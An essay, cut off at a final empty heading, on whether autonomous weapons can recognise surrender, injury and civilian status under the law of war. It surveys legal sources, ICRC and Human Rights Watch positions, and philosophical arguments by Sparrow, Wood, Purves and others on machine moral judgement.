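# Can autonomous weapons be given the ambiguous judgements of combat?

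## Who may not be attacked, and where the rules call for judgement

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Suppose one of them, a small tracked vehicle with a camera and a machine gun, comes round the bend of a trench, and the enemy soldier standing there lowers his rifle. He may be surrendering, he may be wounded and unable to hold the weapon, or he may be shifting his grip before he fires. If he is surrendering, the law of war forbids anyone to shoot him. A human soldier would have to judge which it was, perhaps in a second or two, and human soldiers sometimes get this wrong. Lawyers, soldiers, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether anyone may leave the judgement to a machine that has no human moral reasoning, and part of their disagreement is over what sort of judgement it is.

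### How an autonomous weapon comes to fire

The definition above is close to the US Department of Defense's. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view because many states, campaign groups and scholars share it. It does not require artificial intelligence, and it is broad enough to include landmines, missiles that home in on radar stations, and interceptors that armed forces have owned for decades. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. In 2026 a group of government experts, meeting under the UN convention that restricts particular conventional weapons, agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that is close to the American one but adds that the strike results in loss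 of life. Lundgren and Wood find even this too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.

The definition of an autonomous weapon excludes remotely operated weapons, whose strikes a human decides from a distance. It also excludes drones that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked.

*Target profiles* (2019), by Article 36, contrasts autonomous weapons with ordinary ones. (Article 36 is a British arms control campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful.) A gunner fires a shell to land where and when someone believes the enemy will be. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target and the area and period in which the weapon will be active. The weapon then operates without him. Its sensors take readings of the surroundings. Software, or a simple mechanism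 in older weapons, compares those readings with a target profile, the general pattern of sensor readings (shape, heat, movement) that triggers a strike. If the readings match and any other conditions built into the weapon hold, it fires without anyone having looked at the readings. If they do not match, it keeps sensing.

The crudest example is a landmine. In a common type of anti-personnel mine, the sensor is a spring and the profile is any weight above roughly 10 kilograms. The designers had soldiers in mind, but a child or a sheep also weighs more than that. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, but a farmer's tractor still fits it. Other weapons in service identify targets by the heat and shape of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile. What a profile covers nearly always differs somewhat from what the user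 meant to hit. Narrowing the profile makes the weapon miss some of its intended targets, and loosening it puts more bystanders at risk.

A profile for people would have to rely on stand-ins of the same kind. Article 36's policy note on the targeting of people mentions contours, features and gestures that a camera or an ultrasonic sensor could detect. When the man in the trench lowers his rifle, a few of these readings change. Whether that change prevents the strike depends on how the developers built the profile, perhaps years earlier, and on how the user set up the weapon that morning. The user also did not have this man in view. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) observe in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that the people who configure and deploy such a weapon will not necessarily know its exact targets, or where, when and in what circumstances it will apply force.

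Few of the autonomous weapons in use today would encounter him. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law protecting victims of war, armed forces typically use them against incoming missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. These are military objects by their nature, regardless of who is near them. Most such weapons operate where there are no civilians, or behind barriers that keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator watches nearly all of them in real time and can call off an attack. The rapid-fire guns that defend ships from missiles are one example. Mines are the major exception. Armies laid them with far fewer constraints, and the resulting harm led states to adopt a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

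The ICRC sees these limits loosening. It points to the rapid integration of AI into targeting, to work on swarms, to offensive systems such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit, and to a widening range of targets and situations. It is describing where military interest and money are going, and gives no counts of weapons or strikes. It is also campaigning for a treaty that would ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons before armies develop them. Still, the trend matters for the man in the trench because he, unlike a radar, can surrender.

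### Out of the fight

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, rests on the rule of distinction. Attackers may direct attacks only at lawful targets, never at civilians or people who are *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"). Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states, defines who is *hors de combat*. Customary law, which also binds the parties to a civil war, contains nearly the same rule.

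A person is hors de combat, and so protected from attack, if he is in the power of the enemy, if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or if he is unconscious or so incapacitated by wounds or sickness that he cannot defend himself. Buchan (2018) notes in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* that a person can be so completely at his opponents' mercy that he is no longer a military threat, even if nobody has laid a hand on him. Surrender has to be expressed in some way, but an incapacitated person is protected without any such expression. A wound alone is not enough. A soldier with a shattered leg who can still use his rifle remains a lawful target, so an attacker has to judge what a wounded soldier is still able to do.

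All of these people are protected only if they abstain from any hostile act and do not try to escape. According to the official commentary on the Protocol, hostile acts include trying to communicate with one's own side and destroying equipment, even one's own, to keep it from the captor. A prisoner who reaches for a radio may therefore lose his protection, and so may a wounded man who reaches for a grenade.

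The article protects anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat. Because of the words "should be recognized", the rule depends on what an attacker ought to have noticed, and he cannot escape it by failing to look. A rifleman who shoots a man with raised hands in daylight at twenty metres has broken the rule, whatever he thought he saw. He has not broken it if he fires into smoke so thick that nobody could have seen the man's raised hands. The drafters had human attackers in mind, and people disagree about how to apply "should" when the only observer on the spot is a sensor.

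The ban on attacking people hors de combat protects soldiers during the short and dangerous time between laying down their arms and becoming prisoners of war. Michael Cottier, in a passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, explains that they do not become prisoners of war until they come into the enemy's power.

### What counts as surrender

The treaties give little detail on what counts as surrender. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 protected an enemy who had laid down his arms, and the 1977 Protocol requires only a clear expression of intent. Buchan examined states' military manuals to fill this gap and proposed a three-stage test. Under this test, a person has surrendered if he has done something positive that clearly shows he no longer means to take part in the fighting, if the other side can reasonably be expected to discern the offer in the circumstances, and if he has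 submitted unconditionally to his captor. Buchan calls his conclusions tentative because states have seldom had to argue over a real surrender in legal terms.

In the opening question, it is up to the soldier to show that he is surrendering. Many manuals accept laying down one's weapon and raising one's hands as a sign of this. The official commentary adds that a soldier taken by surprise can raise his arms to surrender while still carrying weapons, so a rifle slung on the body does not by itself rule out surrender. Retreat does not count as surrender. The US Department of Defense has illustrated this with the American and British withdrawal from the Chosin Reservoir in Korea in 1950, when a retreating force outnumbered four to one turned and defeated two Chinese armies. An attacker generally does not have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before opening fire, except to aircrew who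 have parachuted from an aircraft in distress and landed in territory their opponent controls. By these rules, the soldier in the trench has probably not surrendered yet, because he has lowered his rifle but not dropped it, though he may be in the middle of surrendering.

Whether an offer of surrender is reasonably discernible depends on the conditions and on how much effort the attacker can be expected to make. Soldiers attacking at speed in the dark may not be able to spot a surrender. But if a commander has his enemy pinned down at a distance, Buchan thinks the law may require him to check through binoculars or night-vision goggles, provided he has them to hand and the delay does not compromise the operation. Buchan also discusses a case from Iraq, revealed in leaked American logs, in which the crew of an Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents had got out of their truck wanting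 to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both insurgents. Buchan agrees with the scholar Adam Roberts, who called the advice "dogmatic and wrong", because troops on the ground can surrender to an aircraft if they make it clear that they are doing so.

Finally, a person who surrenders must continue to submit. On Buchan's reading of state practice, someone who raises his hands and then refuses a reasonable order to kneel or keep still has committed a hostile act and may be attacked again. During the Falklands War of 1982, the question arose of what British troops should do when some Argentines had surrendered and others nearby kept firing. The head of the British army's legal service thought that the troops could stay where they were and order the surrendered men to come forward, so long as this did not expose them to crossfire,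 and that the surrender lapsed if the men refused.

The white flag is the best-known sign of surrender, but states disagree about what it means. The manuals of Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic say it expresses an intention to surrender. For the United States it signals a wish to negotiate. Côte d'Ivoire takes much the same view, and Canada's code of conduct warns that the flag does not necessarily mean surrender. Britain's manual says that in law the flag is only a request that the other side receive a communication, but that in practice it has come to mean surrender when individual soldiers or small parties show it during an action. The Red Cross's study of customary law lists the flag among the usual signs of surrender. Buchan concludes that it is not a legally recognised one, because too many states reject it, and he worries that some armies are teaching their soldiers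 to rely on a signal that the enemy may read differently.

### Trickery, quarter and doubt

Soldiers have reason to distrust these signals because people fake them. Perfidy is the war crime of abusing an enemy's trust in legal protection in order to harm him, and the standard example is feigning surrender to kill or capture him. It can be hard to tell from confusion. At Goose Green in the Falklands, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two of his men walked forward to accept what they took for a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. American military lawyers, who use the incident in teaching, think it was arguably treachery if the men who raised the flag also fired the shots, but not if the shots came from another group who had not seen the flag.

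An army is not allowed to stop taking prisoners just because it fears being tricked. The law prohibits denial of quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening an adversary with this, or conducting hostilities on that basis. The third can happen without an order, which is why it comes up in arguments about weapons that may be unable to recognise a surrender.

Civilians are immune from attack "unless and for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities. Applying that rule requires two judgements, the first of which is whether what a person is doing counts as direct participation. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he is taking them to help the enemy, he is participating directly and soldiers may shoot him while he does it, but if he means to sell them for his own profit, nobody may attack him, even though his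 movements could be identical. The second judgement is when his participation starts and ends. On the usual view, a civilian who fights now and then regains his protection in between, while the United States holds that someone who fights repeatedly does not regain it each time he stops. Members of an armed group whose continuing role is to fight may be attacked at any time unless they are hors de combat.

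Additional Protocol I expressly requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to presume that he is. Article 36 argues that the sight of a gun would not be enough to rebut this presumption, even combined with data on the person's clothing, gestures, height and location. The presumption covers doubt about whether someone is a fighter at all, but a known soldier who wants to surrender has to make that clear himself, and on Buchan's account an ambiguous gesture leaves him a target. Some summaries of the law blur this distinction. Article 36's, for example, applies the presumption to any doubt about whether a person is a legitimate target, which would give a soldier whose surrender is ambiguous much more protection.

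### Three kinds of gray area

People who call combat decisions ambiguous can mean different things, which the debate over autonomous weapons often confuses. It may be hard to see what a person is doing, to know what the act means, or to decide what to do once both are clear. A better camera would help with the first problem but might not help with the other two.

Difficulty in seeing is the plainest of these. In the Gulf War of 1991, American tanks fitted with plough blades broke through the Iraqi defences, then turned and filled in the trenches. They buried Iraqi soldiers, some of whom, by Buchan's account, had been trying to surrender. According to the official American report on the war, the matter was one of reasonableness, and a man who fights until the last possible moment risks that his opponent will not see him give up, or will see it too late to halt the assault. Someone with a clear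 view and a little time could have known what each of those Iraqis was doing, but dust, noise, speed and armour plate kept the tank crews from knowing it.

At Goose Green the British could see the flag, but they could not tell whether it meant surrender or a request to talk, or whether it spoke for every Argentine within range or only for the few men around it. An observer could likewise film every step the thief at the military base takes and still not know whom the weapons are for. In both cases the answer depends on intentions, on conventions that the two sides may not share, and on what has happened over the past hour. More information about the people and their situation may settle it, but a sharper picture of the gesture does not provide that information. A soldier may also face both difficulties at once. At dusk, he may be unsure whether a distant figure has raised his arms and, if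 so, whether he is surrendering or waving to a friend.

In the remaining kind of gray area, the facts are clear but whether to attack is still a matter of judgement. In the same 1991 war, American forces kept attacking Iraqi troops near the border with Kuwait who were clearly retreating rather than surrendering. The attacks were lawful on the usual reading, since retreating soldiers may regroup and fight again, but critics still condemned the killing of men who were leaving. The law permits such attacks but doesn't require them. As Article 36 writes in its note on targeting people, those who decide upon an attack have a choice even when a person fits the description of a valid target.

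The law sometimes requires this kind of judgement. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. A commander may know for certain that the truck parked beside an occupied house is full of ammunition, and have a fair estimate of how many people in the house would die if it were destroyed. He still has to decide whether that is too many, because the treaty doesn't specify how many deaths a given military advantage can justify. The ICRC points out that the advantage gained by destroying identical objects changes with the wider course of the fighting, and some states insist on measuring it over an attack as a whole instead of strike by strike. Two commanders with the same facts could reach different answers without either having misread anything.

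## The case that surrender and injury depend too much on context for a machine

The two commanders with the ammunition truck agreed about the facts, but in the trench the facts are in doubt. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that a machine cannot determine whether the soldier lowering his rifle is surrendering, because that depends on his purpose and situation, and sensors register only the movement.

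### What a target profile leaves out

The ICRC makes this argument in its position paper, last updated in March 2026. To decide whether the law protects a person, an attacker has to assess that person's status, conduct and intent, as well as causality. Causality is why a man who carries shells to a gun in action is taking a direct part in the fighting, while a worker who packed the same shells in a factory generally is not. A camera can record conduct and a uniform usually shows status, but an observer has to infer intent and causality from the context.

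The ICRC's main example, which resembles the case of the man in the trench, compares a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands with one who is getting ready to shoulder his weapon and attack. For a moment both are moving their rifles and arms, so they could look similar to a system that relies on sensor readings, although the law forbids attacking only the first. A person at the scene could also consider the context, such as whether the man's comrades have just given up or whether somebody has called on him to surrender.

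Wounded soldiers behave in even more ways. The ICRC mentions a man who lies unconscious, a man who gestures incoherently in unbearable pain, and a man who moves towards the enemy's line to surrender and get medical care. But unhurt soldiers also lie still when taking cover and move towards the enemy's line when attacking, so posture or movement alone doesn't show that a soldier is wounded.

A combatant can also gain the law's protection within seconds, but the user of an autonomous weapon makes his choices when he activates it. The ICRC therefore holds that armed forces should use these weapons only against targets whose legal classification is unlikely to change before the strike. A military radar that is a lawful target at noon will almost certainly still be one at three o'clock, but an infantryman who fits the user's description at noon may be surrendering when the weapon finds him. Because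 people in combat can move and behave in countless ways, the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using such weapons against them would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. The problem grows with the number of weapons, since an army that released a swarm unable to recognise surrender or helplessness could expect it to strike many men who were already out of the fight, which might amount to denial of quarter.

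### Three intentions in one gesture

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) considers the ethics of autonomous weapons, not their legality. He assumes that in some settings they will tell military from civilian objects very accurately. He even sketches a crude soldier detector, which would count as an enemy every human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That might find a soldier in a trench, but it wouldn't show what he was doing. To recognise a surrender, a weapon would have to register that he had dropped his rifle, left cover and put up his hands.

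Even this would not be enough, because the signs of surrender vary between countries and between kinds of unit. A tank crew typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and climbs out on top of the vehicle or stands beside it. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes on deck. Since the two sides may also have different conventions in mind, Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender ultimately means recognising an intention, and he finds three intentions in the act of surrendering.

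To surrender, a soldier must intend to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control. He must also intend to signal this so that the enemy perceives it. And he must intend the signal to be one that the enemy could miss only by being negligent or unreasonable. A soldier who lets his rifle droop and hopes that somebody will understand may have the first intention, and perhaps the second, but not the third, so his enemy would not be wrong to shoot him.

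Sparrow needs the third intention because surrender is what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a performative, an act that a person carries out by expressing it. Someone who says "I promise" in the right conditions has promised. In the same way, a soldier who signals surrender and really means to stop fighting has surrendered, and it is then wrong to attack him. But his signal obliges the enemy to hold fire only if it is plain enough that the enemy would be at fault for ignoring it. People are extraordinarily good at working out what others mean by their actions. Sparrow traces this ability to millennia of primate evolution, and he expects it to be extremely hard to build a machine that comes close.

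### Feigned surrender and the weapon that always spares

Perfidy makes the task harder, because even an observer who recognises the signal may have to judge whether it is sincere. Sparrow thinks soldiers may sometimes attack people who appear to be surrendering, if they have good reason to conclude that the surrender is a trick.

Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks a squad in the open. The men raise their hands, the weapon breaks off its attack, and they immediately open fire. A machine could plausibly register that as perfidy, but the judgement is harder if the same squad raises its hands again. Sparrow argues that attacking then would be justified only if one were extremely confident that the men had meant their first gesture to signal surrender, that the signal was deceitful, and that they were doing the same thing now. The weapon might have misread the first gesture. The shots might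 have come from someone who had not seen it, as perhaps happened at Goose Green. Or the squad might now sincerely want to surrender.

If a weapon could not tell real surrender from fake, and so spared everyone who appeared to surrender, enemy fighters could easily escape it by raising their hands when it found them and returning to their guns once it had moved on. This would be a crime, but it might go undiscovered and unpunished if the weapon neither recorded nor transmitted what happened, or if somebody destroyed it.

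Autonomous weapons will probably be unable to take prisoners, and Sparrow thinks that soldiers who surrendered to one with no troops nearby to collect them would be within their rights to take up arms again after a reasonable time. He fears that armies would then suspect that every surrender to a machine was a trick, which he calls disastrous. Some people hold that nobody can surrender unless a unit is present to accept it, a view Sparrow draws from the military ethicist Stephen Coleman. If that were right, autonomous weapons would not need to recognise surrender at all, but Sparrow thinks it would arguably make them unethical in a wide range of roles.

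The exploitation problem is at first a military one, because a weapon that always spares apparent surrender does no harm to anyone who is really surrendering. They are put at risk later if an army tires of being fooled and sets the weapon to require stronger evidence of surrender. Unless the weapon can tell sincere surrenders from fake ones, a setting that catches more fakers will also cause more missed surrenders, errors in which a weapon classes a protected person as a lawful target. Human soldiers face the same trade-off, but they can ease it by keeping a man at gunpoint, ordering him to come forward and searching him. A weapon that can only fire or hold its fire cannot make these checks and has to act on a guess.

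### Feelings, and how people behave in front of a machine

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons could not accurately interpret subtle clues to human intentions because they would lack the necessary emotions and contextual and cultural information. A police officer can relate to a suspect as a fellow human being, which helps her read what he is about to do.

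People may well use their own feelings to predict what others will do, but Human Rights Watch gives little reason to think that a system must have a feeling to predict what someone with that feeling will do. It is also cautious in places, saying that a weapon might miss important clues "at least at this point" and that it "seems unlikely" one could ever interpret people as accurately as a human does. The case for requiring cultural knowledge is stronger, because an observer who does not know how people in a region show submission will misread them, whether or not the observer has feelings.

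People may also give more confused signals when a machine is observing them. Human Rights Watch suggests, in discussing police work, that someone facing a machine might not know how to behave, and might show fear or anxiety that the machine wrongly classified as a threat. The same could happen in the trench. A soldier has some idea of how to surrender to another soldier, but there is no settled way to surrender to a tracked vehicle with a gun.

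Earlier critics were blunter. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, quotes the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who wrote in 2010 that no robot or artificial intelligence system had "the necessary properties to enable discrimination between combatants and civilians". Human Rights Watch asserted in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to "sense or interpret" the difference between soldiers and civilians. Sharkey's premise is about the machines of 2010. Better machines could make it false, so it is weak evidence about systems built sixteen years later. The same holds for Sparrow's remark in 2015 that reliable real-time object recognition by moving systems was beyond the best computer vision, though his analysis of the three intentions does not depend on that remark.

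Wood also quotes Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, whose work many critics rely on. The two argued that telling combatants from noncombatants will often require an observer to attribute mental states, such as intentions, to people. But Wood points out that they only warned against optimism about robots among civilians until there had been much more progress, and did not claim that machines could never comply with the law.

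### Very hard, or impossible?

Sparrow reasons that if humans can recognise surrender, a sufficiently sophisticated machine could in principle do so too, though he expected the difficulty to last for "perhaps the next several decades". The ICRC makes the stronger claim that the context of an act "can only be reliably assessed by humans". It cites the conclusion of Sparrow's article to support its statement that autonomous weapons cannot reliably interpret context, but he concludes only that reliable recognition may be beyond machines in some contexts for some years.

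The ICRC would need more than the endless variety of human behaviour to get from Sparrow's claim to its own. Soldiers face the same variety after limited training and experience, and they cope by generalising. A list of postures written in advance cannot cover that variety, but whether a system that also generalises from examples can handle it is an empirical question.

The ICRC also maintains that these assessments cannot be reduced to formulae or numerical values coded into a target profile, or written out in full as rules that can be applied without further judgement. This may be true, and it would count heavily against a weapon that fires at any human shape holding a gun-shaped object. But people often recognise things they have no rules for, and a machine trained on examples does not need its designers to supply rules either. To exclude every such machine, the ICRC would have to identify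 something people use to judge a surrender that no sensor could detect or no computation could use. The obvious candidates are memory of the past hour, knowledge of local custom, and an understanding of what a frightened man is likely to do. A given weapon may lack all of these, but the ICRC has not shown that every possible weapon must.

The word "reliably" is also a problem, because the ICRC is implicitly comparing machines with people but gives no error rates for either. It acknowledges that these judgements are already complex for people. The human tank crews who buried Iraqi soldiers in 1991, for example, did not reliably assess the context.

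Some of the ICRC's confidence comes from a different argument, that the law requires commanders and combatants themselves to determine whether an attack is lawful. If so, even a weapon that recognised surrender perfectly would not relieve them of that duty. This claim is about who must judge, so it does not depend on how well machines can recognise surrender or injury. The argument from context supports the narrower but still important conclusion that a weapon matching sensor readings to a general profile leaves out much of what makes a person protected. The user who activates it cannot supply what is missing, because he does not know whom it will encounter.

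### Wood's reply: the soldier must make himself clear

Nathan Wood, who works on the ethics of military technology at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks the critics have misread the law. He argues that Article 41 leaves it to the soldier to express his intention to surrender clearly, so the other side has no duty to discover what he secretly wants. He adds that the recognised gestures involve or accompany acts that take away a person's ability to do harm, so a man who shouts "I surrender" while still shooting does not automatically gain protection. On this view, a weapon has to recognise a pattern of behaviour, which Wood believes machines can do reliably.

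His reply answers much of Sparrow's problem. If a soldier makes a signal that nobody could reasonably miss, an observer can respond to it without judging whether the soldier is sincere. Article 41 considers only what the soldier expresses and how he then behaves, whereas Sparrow holds that a feigned surrender is not a surrender. A weapon that spared everyone who made a clear signal would spare some fakers, and the guilt would be theirs, but the weapon's owner would still have to accept being exploited.

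The reply is weaker on what counts as a clear expression of surrender. Wood lists the white flag among the internationally recognised signs, but Buchan found that too many states reject it for it to count as one. Wood also says, following the commentary, that aircraft can surrender by waggling their wings, whereas Sparrow knows of no widely agreed signal for aircraft. Wood cites South Korean sentry guns as evidence that machines already recognise surrender, but in a note he says only that some of them "are claimed" to recognise several signs of it.

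The ICRC stresses that the law does not confine surrender to a list of signs. A soldier with a broken arm cannot raise both hands, but if he kicks his rifle away, kneels and bows his head, anyone watching would understand from his actions that he is surrendering. A weapon programmed to recognise only the standard gestures might still classify him as a target, because its designers had not listed what he did.

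Human Rights Watch's discussion of disability shows how ordinary such cases could be. Some disabilities make people move in ways that a system might mistake for a threat, and a deaf or blind person may be unable to respond to a weapon's commands or warnings. In one test that the group describes, an AI model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards, and more data increased its confidence. Shelling can also deafen soldiers. A soldier who refuses a captor's order can lose his protection, so a weapon that could not distinguish refusal from deafness might attack someone whose surrender it had already recognised.

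### People who give no signal

Wood handles civilians by having the weapon hold its fire. Acting as a lookout, directing mortar fire by telephone, carrying supplies to fighters and laying bombs can all count as taking a direct part in hostilities, and he accepts that these acts may be hard to detect. A cautious targeting program would treat all these people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence against them. It would fire only on people it detected using weapons, for example against friendly troops. It would therefore not fire on a child on a street corner who may be a lookout. His side might gain from his being there, but the weapon would not have to determine what he was doing.

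The reply about clear expression does not cover a soldier who is unconscious or too badly hurt to signal. Wood recognises this and treats the wounded separately and with more qualifications. He appeals to the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, which requires courts to judge a commander on the information reasonably available to him when he acted. An infantryman clearing a trench can look at an enemy and hear him scream, but the pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench has virtually no chance of telling whom his first pass has wounded, and the law does not require him to.

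Wood says the standard of care for autonomous weapons will depend on the type of system, its distance from the fighting and its sensors. These factors conflict for the armed vehicle in the trench, which is as close to the enemy as an infantryman would be but may detect less than he could. The person who sent it may see nothing. If poor sensors lowered the standard, an army could reduce its duty to the wounded by fitting its weapons with worse sensors. Wood rejects that inference. He writes that a system's limitations excuse no one and instead determine where commanders may use it. But he relies on proportionality to set those limits, and the treaty rule weighs harm to civilians, so it gives a wounded enemy soldier little protection.

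Who belongs in this group is also disputed. The official commentary treats a defenceless adversary as out of the fight whether or not he has laid down his arms. Wood disagrees because an unarmed man can still kill, and anyone who is neither captured nor incapacitated can choose to go on fighting. If the commentary is right, an autonomous weapon would sometimes have to spare a soldier because he was defenceless, even if he was neither wounded nor signalling surrender.

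Wood concedes that a weapon certain to kill every enemy combatant would be unlawful. He therefore says that nearly all autonomous weapons must have some minimal means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless commanders use them in a way that avoids the problem, such as for a single strike that cannot hit men whom the same attack has already wounded. Elsewhere he suggests that attackers who cannot recognise incapacity must target only enemies who are clearly not incapacitated. That would protect a man lying motionless, but also an unhurt sniper who kept still. It would give less protection to the soldier in the trench if he has lowered his rifle because his arm no longer works. He is upright, in uniform and still holding a weapon, and a sensor might not detect that he cannot use it.

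## The case that killing requires moral reasoning

Some philosophers would object to letting an autonomous weapon fire on people even if it could recognize every sincere surrender and tell when a soldier was too badly injured to fight. They hold that deciding to kill someone takes moral reasoning, and that a machine would not be reasoning morally even if it got the answer right every time.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made the best-known case for this view in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They thought that many earlier objections to autonomous weapons depended on faults in the technology of the day, which engineers might fix, and that many would count equally against driverless cars, which most people welcome. They wanted an objection that would hold however good the machines became and that would apply to weapons in particular.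 They offered two arguments, one about whether anyone can write moral judgement down and one about a machine's reasons for acting.

### Judgement and codes

Moral judgement is codifiable if somebody could write it down in full, as rules that anyone could then apply without further judgement. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, sets out the argument like this:

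1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

This becomes an objection to using the weapons only if decisions to kill in war require moral judgement. Purves and colleagues take that premise from just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when wars, and acts within them, are justified. They read the theory as requiring those who fight to be moral agents.

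They mainly try to show that moral judgement cannot be codified. John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would sometimes strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that good moral judgement relies on general principles at all. Even philosophers who believe in moral rules, such as John Stuart Mill, accept that people need judgement to apply them. The commander with the ammunition truck needs judgement to apply the rule against excessive civilian harm, and he would need it again to apply a further rule defining "excessive".

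Purves and colleagues leave open what moral judgement consists of. It might require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's intuitions about cases until they fit together. They think a computer could have none of these. They rely partly on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that explicit instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions.

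The argument is weakest in its claim that a machine needs a code, which receives much less defence. A machine might learn to recognise surrender from examples, and Danaher points out that it might pick up moral principles in the same way, without anyone stating them. He adds that engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain in silicon, which would also avoid the need for a code.

A defender could reply that a trained system is still a program, and that its code is the millions or billions of numbers that training has set. But this changes the meaning of "codifiable" from "statable as rules" to "computable". McDowell doubted that anyone could state a decent person's moral outlook as rules. He did not show that no computation could reproduce that person's judgements. A trained system needs moral judgement to be computable, but does not need it to be statable as rules, and McDowell's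 and Dancy's work gives no reason to think that moral judgement isn't computable.

Purves and colleagues claim that their conclusion, if correct, holds for every future machine "into perpetuity". Danaher says he would not bet his life on it, and notes that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do tend to be disproved. The argument does count against weapons that have only a fixed list of rules, as most autonomous weapons in service do. It doesn't exclude a weapon that has learned from examples, though learning from examples doesn't guarantee good judgement. Researchers have to test how well language models and other trained systems handle moral cases.

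Even if killing requires moral reasoning, the weapon may not have to do it. The philosopher Susanne Burri, quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, says autonomous weapons don't have to be "morally sophisticated deliberators". A conscientious officer can do the moral thinking beforehand and use the weapons only where they can identify conditions that make killing permissible. A weapon that hunts submarines in the open ocean during a war might meet that standard, but one sent into a trench probably would not.

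### Lawful targets whom soldiers spared

Soldiers sometimes decline to kill people whom the law allows them to kill. If moral judgement involves more than any code can specify, it should be visible in these cases, because the law did not require the soldiers to hold their fire.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer collected several examples of soldiers who refused to shoot an enemy, under the heading "naked soldiers". The poet Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath behind the lines and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, held his fire when an enemy soldier ran along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but that a man in that state was visibly "a fellow-creature". The Italian officer Emilio Lussu had an Austrian officer in his sights, watched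 him light a cigarette, and could not shoot a man who was alone and unaware of him. None of the three targets had surrendered or been wounded. Walzer accepts that the rules of war allow soldiers to kill such men, but he thinks the refusals reveal something about what a right to life means.

It is hard to find a rule behind these refusals. Nakedness can't be the test, since Orwell's man was half dressed and Lussu's was in uniform. All three men were off guard and busy with something ordinary. Someone could write a rule against firing on any soldier who is alone, unaware and not holding a weapon, and a machine with a good enough sensor could apply it. But the rule would also protect a gunner asleep beside his gun, who might be shelling a town an hour later, and few armies would accept that. The soldiers who held their fire in Walzer's examples do not seem to have had a rule in mind. Graves,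 for example, handed his rifle to a sergeant, who by Graves's account hit the man in the bath.

If an army did adopt such a rule, the bather would be better off. A weapon that followed it would spare him every time, whereas in 1915 his life depended on who was holding the rifle. But nobody would be responding to him in particular, as Orwell responded to the man with the trousers. Whether that matters depends on whether the reasons behind an act matter in themselves. A soldier in an equally pitiable situation that the drafters had not thought of would get no mercy at all, which would matter to him either way.

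Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes a harder case in *Army of None* (2018). His sniper team was hiding on a mountain near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan when a girl of about five or six came out of a village with some goats and walked a long loop around them, glancing at them. The soldiers later realised that a chirping they had heard was her radio, and that she was reporting their position to the Taliban. Fighters came soon afterwards. Scharre says nobody in the team suggested shooting her. He believes it would have been lawful, because she was taking a direct part in hostilities and the law of war sets no minimum age for that, but wrong.

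Some lawyers would question Scharre's claim that the law allowed soldiers to shoot the girl. The ICRC's guidance on direct participation in hostilities says that attackers should use no more force than they need in the circumstances, and soldiers who could have caught a small child, or moved away, hardly needed to shoot her. But if Scharre is right, a machine guided only by the law of war could have killed her without breaking any of its rules.

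Even so, a rule could capture this restraint much more easily than the restraint in Walzer's cases. "Never fire on a young child" is short, and most people would accept it. A weapon would have to judge age from size and movement, and would make mistakes with teenagers, but a five-year-old would be much easier to classify. Wood's cautious targeting program, which fires only on people it identifies as using weapons, would spare her without any concept of a child. Scharre's story is good evidence that the law of war is an incomplete code, but weaker evidence that no code could be good enough, because anyone who has heard the story can add the missing rule.

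A rule about children would still have drawbacks. Suppose a boy of ten is about to set off a bomb beside a crowded clinic. A soldier might shoot him, with horror, if there were no other way to stop him. A weapon following a rule without exceptions would let the bomb go off, and an exception for grave and immediate danger would require the weapon to judge the danger. Even after deciding not to shoot the girl, the soldiers on the mountain still had to decide what they should do about her. They could have searched her or kept her with them until they left, but a weapon able only to fire or hold fire would not have those choices.

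### The option of not firing

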